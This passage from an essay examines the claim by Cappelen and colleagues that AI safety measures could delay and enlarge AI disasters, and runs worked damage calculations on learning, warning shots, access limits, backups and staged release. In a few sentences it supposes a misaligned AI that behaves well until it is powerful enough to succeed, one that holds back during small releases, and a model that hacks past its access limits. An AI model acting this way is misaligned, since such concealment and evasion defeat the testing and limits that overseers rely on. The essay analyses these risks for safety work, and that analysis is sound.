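Cappelen and colleagues reply that no one can be sure an AI disaster is inevitable, and that an early disaster might prevent a later one. If losing the village led the town to defend itself, the loss could save lives overall. To do so through the town alone, it would have to raise the town's chance of survival by more than 2,000/30,000, or about 7 percentage points. They also suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more funding and so bring the final disaster sooner. They concede that the net effect of safety measures in such a case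 is complicated, which is a much weaker conclusion than saying people should not add them.

Another holist reply is that people learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues consider the version in which a worse failure teaches more, as a broken ankle might teach a climber more than a bruise. They answer that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse, so repeated climbs strengthen their case.

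That answer leaves out how often the climber falls. Suppose each failure returns the system to its original power, just as a fall returns the climber to the ground. Without the measure, a failure does 1.25 units of damage every two years on average. With it, a failure does 2.5 units every four years. Both come to 0.625 units a year, so the measure makes no difference to total damage in the long run. It would reduce the total if damage grew more slowly than 20% a year and increase it if damage grew faster.

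Learning could also support the argument against safety measures, because people would learn sooner from an early failure. Suppose that after the first failure, however bad it was, people cut the yearly chance of another to 5%. Total expected damage over five years is 1.41 without the measure and 1.19 with it. Over ten years it is 2.42 without the measure and 2.60 with it, so the measure slightly increases expected damage. But this assumes that people can learn how to reduce the risk only from a disaster. The aviation industry learned mostly from small failures, and a measure that prevents 10,000 deaths can still leave near misses for people to study.

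Holists can also point to the benefits of AI. In the original example, the first failure comes after an average of one failure-free year if people do nothing, and three if they use the measure. If the first failure ends the benefits, the two extra years of benefits have to make up for 1.25 units of extra damage, so each year has to be worth more than 0.625 units. If a unit is 10,000 deaths, AI would have to do more good each year than saving 6,250 lives. Cappelen and colleagues think such calculations are too speculative, since AI could cure cancer or create a terrible virus. The same uncertainty weakens their own estimate that the world would be better without the measure.

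### Disasters as warnings

The best reason to focus on the first failure is that it might make people stop developing AI. *AI Survival Stories* argues that an accident could convince governments that AI is dangerous and help them agree on a ban. It cites the *Hindenburg* disaster, which ended the development of airships. But cars kill more than a million people a year, and no one has banned them. According to the paper, an accident would be more likely to lead to a ban if it were large, clearly the fault of an AI system and hard to blame on something fixable.

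Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that this would work. People who profit from AI could dismiss a small accident as a technical glitch, while a near-extinction might come too late. A misaligned AI might also give no warning, behaving well until it is powerful enough to succeed. If so, leaving out safety measures would not cause an early, mild failure, and the third premise would be false for the kind of AI that worries people most.

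They also object that it is probably wrong to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. The philosophers answer that they want people to use accidents that happen anyway, not to cause accidents or stand by when they could be expected to help. That avoids much of the ethical problem, but it also lets people keep their safety measures and still campaign for a ban after an accident. Keeping them might even make people more convincing, since Sterri and Skjelbred point out that it is hard to argue for safety after an accident you did nothing to prevent.

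### Limiting the damage directly

Mitigation targets the second premise by reducing the damage from a failure, for example by stretching a net below the climber. Cappelen and colleagues object to ordinary mitigation, such as a drug against a virus that an AI system is about to spread, only if it encourages faster development. But they doubt that it can prevent a final catastrophe, because it relies on the same fallible people and devices as prevention does. Damage is also harder to undo than to cause, and deaths can't be undone at all.

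They add that mitigation could backfire by making the timing of failures less predictable. When damage grows faster and faster, a late failure adds more harm than an early one avoids. At 20% growth a year, the effect is small. A failure after three years does 1.73 units of damage, while a failure equally likely after one year or five does 1.84 on average, about 7% more. Any measure that cut the damage by a tenth would more than offset this.

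They also concede that handles fixed to the cliff could be a great idea. The handles would help the climber get higher, but she could grab them to slow her fall, so the expected injury might be smaller even though the fall is longer. In the worked example, a measure that halves both the yearly chance of failure and the damage leaves expected damage at the first failure unchanged at 1.25. If it cuts the damage by more than half, expected damage at the first failure falls.

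A fixed limit on damage would do better still. If no failure can do more than 1 unit of damage, however powerful the system becomes, the first failure does 1 unit whenever it happens, so delaying it doesn't make it worse. Over five years, total expected damage would be 2.5 units without the safety measure and 1.25 with it.

Narrow permissions can provide such a limit. *The AI Safety Paradox*, a post by an engineer at the Collective Intelligence Project, recommends fixed quotas, limits on how often a program can make requests, isolated networks and separate agents for separate jobs. An agent that reads web pages does not need every function of a browser. The post also claims that developers who see a chatbot refuse to write malicious code take this as permission to leave out security controls. This would be a form of risk compensation, but the post gives no data on how often it happens.

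A limit on an agent's access works only while it holds. Owners may loosen it after the agent has built a good record, and a model that is good at hacking may get past it.

Making actions reversible reduces damage without making failures rarer. If deleting a database destroys 100,000 minutes of work, but a backup restores everything within an hour in 95% of cases, the average loss falls to 0.05 × 100,000 + 0.95 × 60, or about 5,060 minutes. The backup must be out of the agent's reach, and someone has to notice the fault while a good copy still exists. Holding a payment for a day before sending it works similarly. Neither measure helps once an agent has published a secret or someone has died.

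Staged release means giving a system to a few users first and to more only if it works well. A fault that would cost $1 million a week across all customers costs about $10,000 a week if it appears while only 1% of them have the system. This brings failures forward to when they do little damage, which is what Cappelen and colleagues hoped to gain by withholding safety measures. Staged release does not require anyone to accept a disaster, and the developers can fix the fault before the next stage.

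But a small release, like a short test, can miss rare faults, and an AI that waits for wider access before it misbehaves would pass every early stage.

Such measures may also keep a failure from becoming final. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the initial failure, its spread, the failure of protective barriers and the loss of any chance to recover as separate steps that each need an explanation. If each of the last three steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, one in eight initial failures becomes final. Halving any one of those chances reduces this to one in sixteen. Isolated networks can slow the spread, and backups and independent supplies can help people recover, even if no one can prevent the initial failure.
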